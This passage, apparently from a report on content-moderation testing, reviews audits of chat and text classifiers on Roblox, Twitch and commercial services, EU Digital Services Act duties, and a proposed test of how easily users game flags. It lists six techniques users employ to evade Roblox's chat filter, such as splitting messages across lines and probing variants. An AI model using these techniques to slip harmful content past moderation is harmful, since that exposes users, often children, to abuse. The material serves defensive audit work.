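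For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues recorded public servers for four popular games in 2024 and 2025. Software converted the recordings into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox's filter had masked at least part of 88,273 of these, or 4.3%.

To study evasion, the researchers selected users with at least seven masked messages, spread across the games and across users with high and low shares of masked messages. They read the chat histories of 94 users, 12,612 messages in all, and stopped when further histories revealed no new techniques. They identified six classes:

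- spreading a message over several lines, which was the most common
- rewording a blocked message or giving the same information in another form
- altering the spelling of a blocked word
- using code words or abbreviations
- replacing letters with numbers or symbols
- trying one variant after another to find out what the filter allows

Users often adapted within their next few messages. After the filter masked the name of an app, for example, one user complained and then gave the name in pieces. Keeping the filter's rules secret offers little protection here, because the hash marks immediately show users which wording failed.

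**How concentrated evasion is.** A small group of users sent most of the masked messages, though the paper shows this only in a graph, without a percentage. Kaushik and colleagues infer that a few users are responsible for most of the harmful content. The graph can't establish this because it includes only messages the filter caught. Someone who evaded the filter from the start would have few masked messages and would not have been eligible for the sample of 94.

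The same problem affects their recommendation to use a slower, more capable model on users whose messages the filter has often masked. This would be cheaper than using that model on everyone and would make repeated attempts to evade the filter riskier, but it would miss the users most skilful at evasion.

The study doesn't show what share of blocked users try again or how often they succeed. The researchers also removed duplicates from the recordings by deleting messages that were more than 85% similar to another. Changing one letter in a 20-character message leaves it 95% similar to the original, so this step may have deleted many retries with small spelling changes. On the other hand, some apparent evasion may be children's ordinary misspellings or errors by the software that read the screen.

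Kaushik and colleagues separately used a language model to search for unsafe conversations that the filter had missed. On a labelled sample, the model found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 32% of those it picked were unsafe. They then reviewed 440 of its picks from the full data and confirmed that 322 were unsafe, including cases of grooming and threats. The review proves that serious abuse gets past the filter, but it doesn't measure how often.

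### Comparing the audits with laboratory tests

The Twitch audit and the laboratory tests both show that small changes to the form of a message can defeat a classifier. AutoMod missed up to 96% of altered phrases, and MTTM, the 2023 text study, reported error rates of up to 83.9% for Google's service. Both audits of hate-speech detection also found that classifiers often flag people who quote or oppose abuse, a problem that HateCheck reveals in language models.

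In the commercial audit, altered spelling explained at most 3% of the misses that Hartmann and colleagues examined, while implicit hate explained between 19% and 28%. The missed posts came from existing datasets, and most of the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise their spelling from these services. A change that is rare in such data can still work nearly every time someone tries it. The share of misses is therefore useful for deciding how to reduce today's errors, but the success rate of each change is a better guide to what would happen if more users adopted it.

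A more serious mismatch is that the metamorphic studies in the previous section altered one message, image or clip at a time, whereas the most common technique on Roblox used several messages. A classifier could pass all of these tests and still fail against that technique. To cover it, testers would have to treat a short sequence of messages as the input and check whether readers can recover the blocked meaning from what gets through.

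Roblox users also learn from each failure, which a test based on random draws doesn't capture. This supports adding guided searches to tests of content classifiers. The search should use only what a user would see, which on Roblox is the masked text and not the model's score.

None of the three audits shows how bot owners change their accounts, so the changes that Cheon and colleagues allowed in their bot-detection experiment, such as posting thousands more tweets, remain assumptions. Testers can't infer from evidence that people disguise words in chat whether bot owners buy old accounts or follow more people.

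### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms moderate content. In the official text from the Council of the EU, these articles matter most for testing:

- **Article 15 (reporting).** Companies must report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.
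- **Article 34 (risk assessment).** Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large must assess their systemic risks every year. They must analyse how intentional manipulation of the service affects those risks, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation.
- **Article 37 (independent audits).** The same platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises.

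None of these articles requires a platform to measure how many of its flags users could remove by altering their posts. Article 34 is broad enough to cover such a test, and Article 35 lists testing algorithmic systems among the measures a platform may take to reduce its risks. But the annual audit assesses whether the platform has met its legal duties, so an auditor could examine how the platform analysed manipulation without running its classifier on an altered post.

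Audit reports must describe the methods used, so readers can look in them for any test of evasion. The European Commission has written more detailed rules on audit procedures, methods and report templates, partly so that the public can compare platforms.

#### What "accuracy" should mean

The Act doesn't define accuracy. The share of posts classified correctly can be misleading when few posts break the rules. If 20 posts in 10,000 break them, a classifier that clears every post is 99.8% accurate even though it misses all 20.

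Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall rather than a single summary figure, which would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. They connect these measures to the rights that the Act has to balance, since wrongly flagging a post interferes with freedom of expression and missing a rule-breaking one may leave people exposed to discrimination.

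Measuring recall requires people to label many cleared posts to find the few violations among them. Wei and colleagues propose using a classifier to sort posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules, then sampling from each group. This gives an unbiased estimate with less labelling, as long as the calculation accounts for the size of each group.

Accuracy, precision and recall don't measure how easily users can game a classifier. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same posts, 20 of which break the rules. Each correctly flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 4 harmless posts, so both have 80% precision and 80% recall. Permitted rewrites could clear 12 of the first classifier's correct flags but only 2 of the second's. If users made all those rewrites, recall would fall to 20% for the first classifier and 70% for the second.

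Recall measured on recent posts captures some evasion, because some of those posts come from users who have already adapted to the classifier. A sudden fall in recall could mean that a new evasion technique is spreading. But recall falls only after users have found the technique, and the main reason to test for responsiveness is to identify it before they do.

### What a responsiveness test would require

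An outside auditor could already run such a test for text on any service that accepts queries. Testing 1,000 flagged posts with 59 rewrites each, the minimum for a 5% threshold, would take 59,000 queries. On Microsoft's service, this would cost $23.60 at the price Hartmann and colleagues report, $0.40 per 1,000 queries. It would take about an hour and 40 minutes at the service's paid limit of 10 queries a second.

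Human labour would cost far more. The auditor first needs a list of permitted rewrites, and the six classes from Roblox are a reasonable starting point for chat. People then have to check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. To prove that a flag is gameable, they need to check only rewrites that the service cleared. To estimate the share of rewrites that evade the flag, they also have to check a sample of those it flagged, since rewrites that changed the meaning would distort the estimate in either group.

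Ideally, the provider would also keep one version of the model available for the whole test and tell the auditor which version it is. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose the dates of the models behind their services. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments about three months later and got consistent results, which is some evidence that the models had not changed much.

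Accounts are much harder to test from outside than messages. An auditor can send 59 versions of a message, but an account that has posted 1,000 times can't be returned to its earlier history for the next test. To test 59 changes properly, the auditor would need 59 matching accounts, and the platform might ban them for reasons unrelated to the changes, as Twitch did with the chatbots.

The practical solution is to run the classifier on hypothetical accounts, which requires the platform's cooperation. A tester would need:

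- a fixed copy of the classifier, or a private way to query it, with the threshold the platform uses
- the features of a random sample of flagged accounts
- a reliable judgement of which of those accounts are really bots
- the rules that connect the features, so that the test excludes impossible accounts
- evidence of how the owners of flagged accounts change them

Independent auditors under Article 37 are well placed to get what these audits need because platforms must give them the relevant data. Article 40 gives academic researchers a narrower route. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, but the article doesn't mention running a platform's classifier on new inputs. The platform can also ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would create significant security vulnerabilities. Sharing a list of flags that users could remove, with the changes that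 would work, might well do so. Researchers could reduce this risk by working on the platform's own systems and publishing only the gaming rate for each class of change.

Platforms that keep records of accounts over time may already have the evidence that is hardest for outsiders to get. They can compare each account's features before and after a warning or temporary restriction, much as Kaushik and colleagues compared messages before and after a block. Changes that became more common after a warning would belong in the action set, and their frequencies could replace the assumption that every permitted change is equally likely. The platform would still have to include changes it hasn't seen, because owners who abandon a flagged account and open a better-disguised one leave no record of a change.
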